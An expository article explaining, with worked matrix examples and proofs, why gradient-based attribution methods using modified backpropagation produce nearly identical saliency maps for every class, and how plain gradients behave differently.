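# Why gradient-based attributions in deep networks converge on a few directions

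## What does a gradient-based attribution method compute?

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature of an input mattered to one chosen output of a machine-learning model. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the chosen output is usually the score of one class. Since each pixel has a score, the scores can be drawn as an image, called a saliency map. People use saliency maps to check individual predictions of neural networks, for example to see whether a brain-scan classifier responds to the right region, or whether the score for "spaniel" comes from the dog or the sofa behind it.

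Many attribution methods place a vector at the network's output to mark the class of interest, then pass it backwards through the layers to the input. In most of these methods, each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix. A long product of matrices can map any starting vector to nearly the same direction, which makes the explanations for all classes nearly the same. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found this problem across a family of popular methods. In one of their examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", computed on the same image, are almost indistinguishable.

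### From a linear model to the backward chain

The usual argument for gradients as explanations starts from a linear model. If the score of class $c$ is $w_c^T x + b_c$, the size of each weight is a fair measure of how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, which together form the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest value across the three colour channels for colour images, and drew the result as a saliency map.

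Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to seed a segmentation algorithm. With a network trained only on image labels, they reached 46.4% error in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on the localisation task. This is decent evidence that the gradient carries information about where the object is. It is much weaker evidence that the map depends on the class, because in a picture with one prominent object, a map of the object and a map of the evidence for the class look alike.

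To see where the class enters, one has to write the gradient out. In the simplest kind of network, layer $l$ multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights $W_l$ and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+, \qquad h_0 = x, \qquad h_n = f(x).$$

The last vector, $f(x)$, holds one score per class. The first layer's weights turn a small change $dx$ in the input into $W_1 dx$. The ReLU then multiplies this change by a diagonal matrix $M_1$, which has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. After one layer the change is $M_1 W_1 dx$, after two it is $M_2 W_2 M_1 W_1 dx$, and so on up to the output. The product of all these matrices is the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs.

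The gradient for class $k$ is row $k$ of that matrix. Picking out a row amounts to multiplying the transposed Jacobian by a vector $v_k$ that has a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and transposing reverses the order of the factors:

$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1\, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_n^T M_n\, v_k .$$

Here $v_k$ is the starting vector, and the product of matrices to its left is the backward chain. (If the output layer has no ReLU, as is usual, $M_n$ is the identity.) The class enters the formula only through $v_k$, since the matrices depend only on the network and the image. The formula also covers convolutions and residual blocks, as Sixt and colleagues point out. A convolution is a matrix multiplication with many repeated weights, and a residual block, which adds its input to its output, contributes the identity matrix plus the derivative of the rest of the block.

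Software multiplies the chain of Jacobians from the right, one layer at a time, so it only has to store a vector instead of the full matrix product. This is ordinary backpropagation, which carries sensitivities back through the network but does not reconstruct earlier activations. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) distinguishes it on this basis from methods that do attempt a reconstruction.

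A small network makes this concrete. It has two inputs, three hidden units and two classes, A and B:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden units receive 3, 1 and −1, so the ReLU switches the third one off. The scores come out as 7 for A and 2 for B. Going backwards for class A, the starting vector $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,1,1)$ after $W_2^T$, then $(2,1,0)$ after the mask, then $(3,1)$ after $W_1^T$. For class B, $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,-1,3)$, then $(1,-1,0)$, then $(0,2)$. Near this input, the score of A rises by 3 for each unit of the first feature and by 1 for each unit of the second, while B responds only to the second. Multiplying the matrices together gives the chain itself,

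$$C = W_1^T M_1 W_2^T=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its columns are the two gradients. A classifier with 1,000 classes has a chain with 1,000 columns. Each input also has its own chain, since a different image switches different units on and off.

### When the starting vector stops mattering

Singular values describe how different the columns of such a matrix can be. Austin (2009) explains them with a picture in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*. Applying a 2×2 matrix to every point on a circle of radius 1 produces an ellipse, and the half-lengths of its long and short axes are the singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A matrix that triples horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones unchanged has singular values 3 and 1. A shear that slides the top of a square sideways by the length of one side has singular values 1.618 and 0.618, and its ellipse is tilted.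 The chain $C$ above has singular values 3.26 and 1.84, so its ellipse is fairly round. Larger matrices work the same way with more axes.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. If $\sigma_2$ is zero, the ellipse collapses to a line segment and the matrix has rank 1, so it maps every vector onto the same line.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by direction alone. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The gradients of A and B, $(3,1)$ and $(0,2)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.32, or an angle of about 72 degrees.

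Now give class B different weights on the hidden units: 4, 2 and 3 in place of 1, −1 and 3. On the two active units these are exactly double the weights of class A, and the chain becomes

$$C'=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=c\,\gamma^T .$$

Its singular values are 7.07 and 0. Any rank-1 matrix splits in this way into a column $c$ times a row $\gamma^T$, and for any starting vector $v$ the result is

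$$C'v = c\,(\gamma^T v).$$

The bracket is a single number, so the starting vector can change only the length and sign of the result. If the number is zero, the map is zero everywhere. Plotting code rescales a map before drawing it, which removes differences in length, and taking absolute values removes the sign too. For example, class A gives $(3,1)$ and class B gives $(6,2)$, so their pictures are identical. Multiplying each by the input gives $(6,1)$ and $(12,2)$, which are still proportional.

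In this toy example, the sameness reflects how the network behaves. Close to $x$, B's score changes twice as fast as A's in every direction. We can infer this only if the chain is made of actual derivatives, and many attribution methods use something else.

### Plain gradients and modified backpropagation

One group of methods keeps the true derivative and changes only what happens around the backward pass.

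Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In a linear model, this product is the feature's contribution to the score. In the first toy network, the method gives $(6,1)$ for class A, and the two values add up to A's score of 7.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. They wanted to account for features that affect the output even where the function is flat. Their example is $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes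 the full output of 1 to the feature.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* because raw saliency maps look speckled and the derivative with respect to a single pixel can swing widely between images that people can't tell apart. They found noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range a good compromise and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

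Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad replace the chain at one input with an average of chains at several inputs, but the same starting vector $v_k$ still multiplies the result from the right.

Modified backpropagation, by contrast, replaces the derivative with another rule in the backward pass, and the resulting score of each unit is usually called its relevance. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe one way to do this, which is to apply the chain rule but replace the slope of each nonlinearity with some other function. Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the z+ rule, which passes back only positive contributions, are all forms of modified backpropagation. Some of them also start the backward pass from the class score instead of 1, which rescales the starting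 vector and reverses its direction if the score is negative.

In the toy network, a small change to the backward rule can change the map substantially. Guided backpropagation applies the mask and then sets any negative numbers in the backward signal to zero. Class A's map stays the same because its signal has no negative numbers. For class B, the signal at the hidden layer is $(1,-1,0)$ under the true derivative and $(1,0,0)$ under the guided rule, which changes the map at the input from $(0,2)$ to $(1,1)$. The first feature now has a positive score for class B, even though that class's output does not respond to it near this input. The cosine similarity between the two classes' maps also rises from 0.32 to 0.89.

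A method's name alone does not show which group it belongs to. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input, apart from a small stabilising term. Sixt and colleagues therefore count it among the gradient methods.

### What "convergence" means here

The gradient of one score is a single vector, so a single attribution always points in one direction. The important question is whether that direction changes when the starting vector changes. In an informal test of this by Smilkov and colleagues, the explanation of "monkey" in a picture of a monkey and a spoon should lie on the monkey, and the explanation of "spoon" on the spoon. Judging by eye, they found that guided backpropagation drew the sharpest maps on some images but separated the classes worst, and they left the reason open.

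Convergence here means that the backward chain approaches a rank-1 matrix, up to scale, as layers are added. Equivalently, the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ of its two largest singular values falls towards zero with depth. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices behave this way under fairly mild conditions. The matrices in the chain depend on the input, so the favoured direction $c$ can still differ from image to image. A fully converged method can therefore produce a different, plausible and detailed picture for each photograph while giving the same picture for every class in that photograph.

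"Converge" has two more common meanings in this literature, and neither applies here. Training converges when the weights settle on a solution, as when Sundararajan and colleagues remark that it may converge to either of two sets of weights that compute the same function. Different methods may also converge on similar explanations. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that on a sufficiently smooth model, any method with certain natural properties gives gradient times input plus a remainder. In practice, though, methods can differ considerably. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can disagree with each other even if each one gives the same map for every class.

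Concentration is a weaker condition than convergence. A chain is concentrated when a few singular directions carry most of it, whether or not the number shrinks to one with depth. A convenient measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. A classifier with 1,000 classes and a participation ratio of 5 has a highly concentrated chain, yet five directions leave plenty of room for the maps of different classes to differ.

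Four 2×2 chains show how these quantities can differ. The first three are the toy network with different weights for class B (in the second, the active weights are 4.1 and 1.9, close to twice those for class A). The fourth is a simple stretch by factors of 10 and 1.

| Map for A | Map for B | Singular values | Participation ratio | Cosine similarity of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 3.26, 1.84 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
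| (3, 1) | (6, 2.2) | 7.13, 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.9996 |
| (3, 1) | (6, 2) | 7.07, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 10, 1 | 1.02 | 0 |

The last row shows that a spectrum alone does not establish class insensitivity, the failure of an attribution to change when a different class is explained. By its participation ratio, the chain in that row has barely more than one direction, and most starting vectors come out nearly aligned. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ begin at right angles and end with a cosine similarity of 0.98. But the starting vectors of the two classes happen to lie exactly along the axes of the stretch, so their maps are orthogonal. Stacking more such layers drives $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ to zero, but the maps stay orthogonal because B's starting vector has no component along the favoured direction.

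In a backward chain, a small singular value may be all that distinguishes one class from another. Without the 0.08 in the second row, the maps for A and B would be proportional. Austin suggests that the smaller singular value is probably noise in a data table with values of 6.04 and 0.22, which is sensible for a table of measurements.

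## Why does a long product of matrices favour one direction?

The simplest long product uses the same matrix every time. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. It triples $(1,1)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. Any other vector is a sum of a piece along each. For example, $(1,0)$ is half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$, so after $k$ multiplications

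$$A^k\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{3^k}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $k=3$ this is $(14,13)$. Numerical analysts use this effect in power iteration to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They start from almost any vector, multiply it by the matrix, rescale and repeat. Each step shrinks the unwanted piece relative to the wanted one by the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest (in absolute value), here 1/3.

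Starting from $(0,1)$ instead gives $(13,14)$. If $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are the starting vectors of two classes, they begin at right angles and end about 4 degrees apart. The difference between them is still $(1,-1)$, so the class information is preserved, but it is now small relative to the vectors themselves, and a picture scaled to fit $(14,13)$ will hardly show it.

Power iteration fails if the starting vector has no component along the favoured direction. For $A$, these starting vectors are the multiples of $(1,-1)$. A starting vector with a 1 for one class and 0 elsewhere always has a component along the favoured direction of $A$, because that direction has only positive entries.

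The layers of a network have different matrices, so power iteration doesn't apply to them directly. *Parametric Poincaré-Perron theorem with applications* (Borcea, Friedland and Shapiro, 2009) restates a theorem of Friedland's that covers some such products. If the factors are invertible and approach a limit matrix that has one unrepeated eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, the product approaches a rank-1 matrix, up to scale. One of the two vectors that make up this rank-1 matrix is an eigenvector of the factors' limit matrix. The other depends on the whole sequence of factors, and Borcea and colleagues know of no easy way to work it out. In a backward chain, where deeper layers join on the right, this second vector is the column $c$, which is the saliency map.

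### One minus sign

Now change the sign of one entry of $A$:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Power | Columns for $A$ | Cosine | Columns for $B$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.8 | (2, 1), (−1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 0.976 | (3, 4), (−4, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (14, 13), (13, 14) | 0.997 | (2, 11), (−11, 2) | 0 |

$B$ turns every vector by about 27 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of $\sqrt5$. Both of its singular values are $\sqrt5$, so for every power $B^n$ the ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ is 1 and the columns are orthogonal.

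The entries of $A$ and $B$ have the same absolute values, but the dot product of the columns is $2+2=4$ for $A$ and $-2+2=0$ for $B$, because the minus sign makes the terms cancel. A minus sign doesn't always have this effect. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$ has the same eigenvalues as $A$, 3 and 1, and its powers line up along $(1,-1)$ as quickly as those of $A$ line up along $(1,1)$. Long products of random signed matrices usually favour one direction too, though more slowly. Negative entries therefore make it possible to avoid convergence, but their effect in a real network depends on the weights.

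### The shrinking cone

If the matrices have no negative entries, terms cannot cancel, and a geometric argument works even when every layer has a different matrix. Let $M_n=A_1A_2\cdots A_n$ be the product of the first $n$ factors, counted from the input. Each column of $M_{n+1}=M_nA_{n+1}$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $M_n$, with weights from a column of $A_{n+1}$. Since no weight is negative, each new column lies in the cone of the old columns, which is the set of all their non-negative combinations. The cone of the new columns therefore lies inside the cone of the old ones.

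The cone is 36.9 degrees wide for $A$, 12.7 degrees for $A^2$ and 4.2 degrees for $A^3$. For $B$, the argument fails at the first step. The second column of $B^2$ is $-1$ times $(2,1)$ plus 2 times $(-1,2)$, which equals $(-4,3)$ and lies outside the cone of those two vectors.

The layers nearest the input set the first cone, and every deeper layer can only select directions within it. The last layer separates the classes, yet it can change the direction of the map the least. Sixt and colleagues state that the influence of later matrices decreases in a chain of finite depth.

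But a cone inside another need not be smaller. Multiplying by the identity matrix leaves the columns unchanged, and multiplying by a permutation matrix only reorders them, so the cone stays the same. A theorem about convergence has to rule out such matrices.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1,A_2,\dots$ that has a limit. It excludes two cases: a column of the limit is zero, or two columns of the limit are orthogonal to each other. Otherwise, according to the theorem,

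$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=\bar c\,\gamma^T .$$

The appendix also requires that no factor has a zero column, because a zero vector has no angle, and that the matrices do not grow in size without bound. The layers of a network come in different shapes, so "has a limit" means that the matrices of each shape converge to their own limit.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if one has a zero wherever the other has a positive entry. The stretch by 10 and 1 in the earlier table is an example.

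The equation describes convergence in direction, not in size. The entries of $A^k$ grow roughly as $3^k$ and have no limit. If we divide $A$ by 4 first, the powers shrink to the zero matrix. In both cases the columns line up along $(1,1)$. The proof therefore uses angles, and the goal is to show that $s_n$, the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns of $M_n$, tends to 1.

The first half shows that $s_n$ never falls. Let $v_i$ be the columns of $M_n$, rescaled to length 1, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the weights that produce the two new columns with the widest angle between them. Then

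$$s_{n+1}=\frac{\sum_{ij}a_ib_j\,v_i^Tv_j}{\left\|\sum_i a_iv_i\right\|\left\|\sum_j b_jv_j\right\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{ij}a_ib_j\,v_i^Tv_j}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)}\;\ge\;s_n .$$

The first inequality holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The second holds because the middle expression is a weighted average of cosines, none of which is below $s_n$. A sequence that never falls and can't exceed 1 must have a limit.

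The second half assumes that this limit is below 1 and seeks a contradiction. There are two ways for $s_n$ to rise. If the average gives some weight to a pair of columns that are closer together than the worst pair, the second inequality is strict. If a new column mixes two old columns that point in different directions, the first is strict, because the sum of two vectors at an angle is shorter than their combined lengths. Either way, $s_n$ grows by some factor above 1. If that factor stayed above 1 by a fixed margin, $s_n$ would eventually pass 1, which is impossible. So $s_n$ can converge to a limit below 1 only if the limiting matrix stops mixing columns, and the authors conclude that this happens only in the cases they excluded.

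This last step has a gap. Consider

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^n=\begin{pmatrix}1&2^n-1\\0&2^n\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither column of $T$ is zero and the two are not orthogonal, yet the cosine between the columns of $T^n$ goes 0.447, 0.6, 0.659 and approaches 0.707 instead of 1. The error in the proof is to keep using the entries of $A_{n+1}$ as the weights in the next mixture after resetting the columns to length 1. Resetting the lengths doesn't affect the angles, but the weights have to change to compensate. In $T^n$ the second column roughly doubles in length at each step while the first doesn't change, so the first column makes up less and less of the mixture.

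After rescaling, the powers of $T$ do at least approach a rank-1 matrix, although the maps of the two classes point along $(1,0)$ and nearly along $(1,1)$. A 3×3 matrix of the same kind doesn't manage even that:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&2&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every pair of columns of $U$ shares the first row, so the theorem should apply. But the second and third columns of $U^n$ never get closer than 60 degrees, and $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ settles at 0.58 instead of falling to zero. The final line of the proof mentions a further exclusion, a column with only one nonzero entry, which would rule out both $T$ and $U$. It isn't enough in general, because

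$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&1&1\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&1&1\\0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

has no such column and fails in the same way.

The gap closes if the columns of every factor sum to 1, as they do under the z+ rule. Each new column is then a weighted average of the old ones. Suppose any two columns of $A_{n+1}$ overlap by at least $\delta$, meaning that the smaller of their two entries in each row, summed over all rows, is at least $\delta$. Two new columns then share at least $\delta$ of their weights, so the distance between them is at most $1-\delta$ times the largest distance between old columns. Non-negative columns that aren't orthogonal always overlap, so the exclusions in the theorem are now sufficient. The size also converges, because the columns of $M_n$ all approach one fixed vector.

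Dividing the second column of $T$ by 3 changes the second column of the $n$-th power to $(1-(2/3)^n,\,(2/3)^n)$, which tends to $(1,0)$, the same as the first column. The mistake in the proof therefore does not affect the case that matters most for attribution, but it would be wrong to cite the theorem for arbitrary chains of non-negative matrices.

### Older results

Hajnal proved in 1976 that products of square non-negative matrices approach a sequence of positive rank-1 matrices "under wide conditions", as *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979) summarises it. They approach a sequence rather than a single matrix because the lengths of the columns can keep changing after their directions have settled. Sixt and colleagues credit similar theorems for square matrices to Hajnal and to Friedland's *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006).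 They add an argument from cosine similarity that needs no algebraic geometry, and point out that one can multiply neighbouring rectangular matrices together until the result is square.

The least realistic condition in Theorem 1 is that the matrices must approach a limit. There is no reason the layers of a trained classifier should. The Coale-Lopez theorem, as stated in *Inhomogeneous products of cyclic irreducible nonnegative matrices*, does not need this condition. It requires that any run of consecutive factors of at least some fixed length multiply to a matrix with no zeros, and that the positive entries of all the factors stay between two fixed positive bounds. Together, these requirements keep any column's share of the mixture from shrinking towards zero, as the share of the first column of $T$ does. $T$ meets the second requirement but not the first, because every power of $T$ has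 a zero in its lower left corner.

*Almost sure convergence of products of 2×2 nonnegative matrices* (2013) considers products of matrices drawn at random from a list. If at least one matrix on the list has more than two nonzero entries, and the sum of the matrices on the list isn't triangular, the product's columns align exponentially fast with probability 1. For triangular matrices such as $T$, the result depends on which diagonal entry tends to be larger.

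### How many layers it takes

A limit theorem says nothing about sixteen layers. For a rate, one can use a theorem that Birkhoff proved in 1957. It measures the distance between two positive vectors with the Hilbert metric,

$$d(x,y)=\log\frac{\max_i\,(x_i/y_i)}{\min_i\,(x_i/y_i)},$$

which ignores length and is zero when the vectors point the same way. *Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) gives the theorem in this form: multiplying both vectors by a positive matrix shrinks the distance at least by the factor

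$$\tau=\tanh(D/4).$$

The number $D$ is the largest distance that can remain between two vectors after the multiplication. To calculate it, pick two rows and two columns of the matrix, multiply the entries on one diagonal of the resulting 2×2 block and divide by the product of the other two. This is a cross-ratio, and $D$ is the logarithm of the largest one. If $R$ is that largest cross-ratio, the coefficient simplifies to

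$$\tau=\frac{\sqrt R-1}{\sqrt R+1}.$$

For $A$ the largest cross-ratio is $(2\cdot2)/(1\cdot1)=4$, so $\tau$ is 1/3. The Hilbert distances between the columns of $A$, $A^2$ and $A^3$ are 1.386, 0.446 and 0.148, and the second and third are each slightly less than a third of the one before. The ratio of the two eigenvalues of $A$ is also 1/3, so the bound can't be any tighter here. Birkhoff's theorem also explains why power iteration works for every positive matrix. Repeated contraction leaves only one positive direction that the matrix doesn't turn, and every positive starting vector converges to that direction.

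The bound also covers products of different matrices, because their values of $\tau$ multiply. Suppose sixteen positive matrices all have cross-ratios of at most 100. Then each $\tau$ is 0.82 or less, and any two columns of the product have a cosine similarity of at least 0.993. If the cross-ratios can reach 10,000, $\tau$ can be as high as 0.98, and the guaranteed similarity drops to 0.07, which is almost no guarantee.

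*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) notes that $D$ is finite only if every entry of the matrix is strictly positive. If even one entry is zero, $\tau$ is 1 and the bound guarantees no contraction for that layer. Matrices in a z+ chain contain many zeros, one for each negative contribution.

A layer with zeros doesn't undo the contraction from other layers, because a non-negative matrix never increases the Hilbert distance, according to *Modeling and Estimation of Discrete-Time Reciprocal Processes via Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2016). If every run of, say, three layers multiplies to a strictly positive matrix, one can apply Birkhoff's coefficient to each run. *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* obtains exponential decay under a condition of this type. Zeros that fill whole rows or columns don't matter much either.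 Under the z+ rule, for instance, a hidden unit with zero activation produces a whole row of zeros because it contributes nothing to any unit above it. *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) extends the coefficient so that it stays below 1 whenever the positive entries fill a rectangular submatrix.

These are all worst-case bounds. To see what typically happens, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier with sixteen layers of weights. They treated every convolution as a 1×1 convolution, so a 3×3 kernel connecting 256 channels to 128 became a 256×128 matrix. They drew entries from a normal distribution and made them non-negative in two ways, either by taking absolute values or by setting the negative ones to zero, which leaves about half the entries at zero. They recorded the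 median cosine similarity between the columns of the product.

In both versions the gap between the cosine and 1 shrank exponentially. The zeros slowed this only a little. After about 7 multiplications the columns had become a single vector, up to floating-point precision.

Convergence is far faster here than in the 2×2 example, mainly because the matrices are wide. Each new column is a positive mixture of hundreds of old ones, so the random differences mostly average out. For independent entries with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, each multiplication by a matrix with $n$ rows divides the gap by roughly $n\mu^2/\sigma^2$. For absolute values of normally distributed numbers and $n=256$, this factor is about 450, compared with about 9 for $A$. The gap is 0.36 after the first matrix, and six more multiplications at this rate bring it below $10^{-16}$, about the limit of double-precision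 arithmetic.

The simulation is good evidence that networks like VGG-16 are deep enough for the product to converge, since seven layers is fewer than half of VGG-16's. It is weaker evidence of how fast the product converges in a trained network, where the entries are not independent and the columns may differ in systematic ways that don't average out. Sixt and colleagues also tried mixtures $\alpha W^+ +\beta W^-$, where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative entries of a random matrix. The chains still converged when $\beta$ was small enough (below about 4 in their experiment), so the strict non-negativity that simplifies the proof isn't necessary for convergence.

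### Convolutions

The simulation also simplifies by treating every kernel as 1×1, which ignores the image's spatial layout. A convolutional layer holds a vector of channels at each location of the image. A 1×1 convolution multiplies each of these vectors by the same small matrix, without mixing locations. For the whole image, this convolution is a large matrix with one block per location and zeros everywhere else. Columns for different locations have no nonzero entries in the same row, so they are orthogonal, which is the case that Theorem 1 excludes.

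Take two locations with two channels each, and let $A$ be the matrix at both. After three layers the columns are

$$(14,13,0,0),\quad(13,14,0,0),\quad(0,0,14,13),\quad(0,0,13,14).$$

The cosine is 0.997 within a location and 0 between locations. A starting vector $(p,q,r,s)$ becomes approximately $13.5\,(p+q)$ times $(1,1)$ at the first location and $13.5\,(r+s)$ times $(1,1)$ at the second, which leaves only one number per location. The layers above can make one part of the image brighter than another, but they can't change the pattern at any location. Sixt and colleagues describe this as convergence that happens only locally.

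Cohn and Nerman found in *On Products of Nonnegative Matrices* that one should expect this kind of partial convergence in general. The columns of a long non-negative product may become proportional only within separate groups. In a stack of 1×1 convolutions, these groups are the locations.

Larger kernels overlap, and the overlap connects the groups. Suppose that each location in the example also receives a tenth of its neighbour's signal, so that the full matrix is

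$$\begin{pmatrix}A&0.1A\\0.1A&A\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns for the two channels at one location align as quickly as before. The columns for the same channel at the two locations also converge toward one direction, but much more slowly, with a cosine of 0.54 after three layers and 0.96 after ten.

How many layers this takes in a real network depends on the size of the feature map, the grid of locations on which a layer operates. With 3×3 kernels, a signal spreads by one location in every direction per layer, so signals from opposite corners first overlap after three layers on a 7×7 grid and after 112 on a 224×224 grid. Image classifiers shrink the grid with depth, so most of the mixing between distant parts of the image happens near the output. The last convolutional stack of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier built from residual blocks, works on a 7×7 grid, and Sixt and colleagues found considerable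 global convergence there even though its kernels are only 3×3. Dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit below, have no separate locations, so they converge globally at once.

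## Does the plain gradient converge too?

Sixt and colleagues claim that the plain gradient does not converge, because convergence can occur only when a method changes the backward rule. By their account, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad do not converge either. Their measurements on trained networks support this claim, but they do not prove it, and their theorem covers only non-negative factors.

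Random-matrix theory seems to contradict them. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine et al., 2026) studies a model of a ReLU network with random weights and proves that the ratio of each leading singular value to the one before it falls to zero as layers are added. This is convergence in the full sense, and it occurs with true derivatives and weights of both signs.

The two claims are compatible because the ratio falls extremely slowly. In a network 512 units wide, sixteen layers hardly separate the two largest singular values, but they spread out the spectrum as a whole. The gradient therefore concentrates on fewer directions without converging to one.

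### Lyapunov exponents

In a long product, each singular value tends to grow or shrink by a steady factor per layer. The logarithm of that factor is the Lyapunov exponent. If $s_{i,L}$ is the $i$-th singular value after $L$ layers, then

$$\gamma_i=\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac1L\log s_{i,L}.$$

The powers of the matrix $A$ from the last section have singular values $3^L$ and 1, so the exponents are $\log 3\approx1.10$ and 0. $B$ turns every vector and stretches all of them equally, so both its exponents are $\log\sqrt5\approx0.80$. The difference $\gamma_1-\gamma_2$ is the long-run growth of $\log(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)$ per layer, which is 1.10 for $A$ and zero for $B$. For random signed matrices the difference is between these values, and for wide ones it is very close to zero.

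Mathematicians have long known that these exponents exist for products of independent random invertible matrices. ReLU layers aren't invertible, because the mask deletes whatever passes through an inactive unit. Haas and colleagues therefore model a layer as an $n\times n$ matrix of independent normal entries followed by a diagonal matrix of gates. Each gate is open with probability $p$, independently of everything else. With $p=1$ every gate is open, and $p=1/2$ resembles a ReLU.

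At infinite depth, some layer in this model will eventually have all its gates closed by chance, which makes the whole product zero. The paper therefore redraws any layer with fewer than $r$ open gates. It then proves that the first $r$ exponents exist and are all different, $\gamma_1>\gamma_2>\dots>\gamma_r$, and that the remaining singular values shrink faster than any exponential. Since the inequalities are strict, $s_{i+1,L}/s_{i,L}$ tends to zero for every $i<r$ with probability 1.

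The gated case relies on a textbook theorem without its invertibility requirement. The authors report that they checked that the textbook proof still works, but they don't write out the adapted version. The ungated case doesn't need this adaptation.

Treating the gates as coin tosses is also a simplification, because in a real ReLU network they depend on the weights and the image. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is still a reasonable approximation when the layers are very wide and the weights are random. The inputs to the ReLUs then behave like independent normal variables with mean zero, so about half are positive, and any single weight has almost no influence on which half. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a trained network.

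### How slowly the first two separate

Haas and colleagues give a closed form for the exponents. Without gates, and with weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\gamma_i=\log(\sqrt2\,\sigma)+\tfrac12\,\psi\!\left(\frac{n-i+1}{2}\right),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to $\log x$ for large $x$. The scale of the weights cancels when we subtract:

$$\gamma_1-\gamma_2=\tfrac12\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac n2\right)-\psi\!\left(\tfrac{n-1}2\right)\right]\approx\tfrac12\log\frac{n}{n-1}\approx\frac1{2n}.$$

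The second direction grows slightly more slowly than the first because it has one fewer random coordinate. A random layer maps the first vector to a vector with $n$ random coordinates. When it maps a second vector, only the part of the output perpendicular to the first output counts as a new direction, and that part has $n-1$ random coordinates.

At $n=512$ the gap is 0.00098 per layer, or 0.016 over sixteen layers, which multiplies $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ by 1.016. Closing half the gates leaves about 256 coordinates and doubles the gap to roughly $1/n$.

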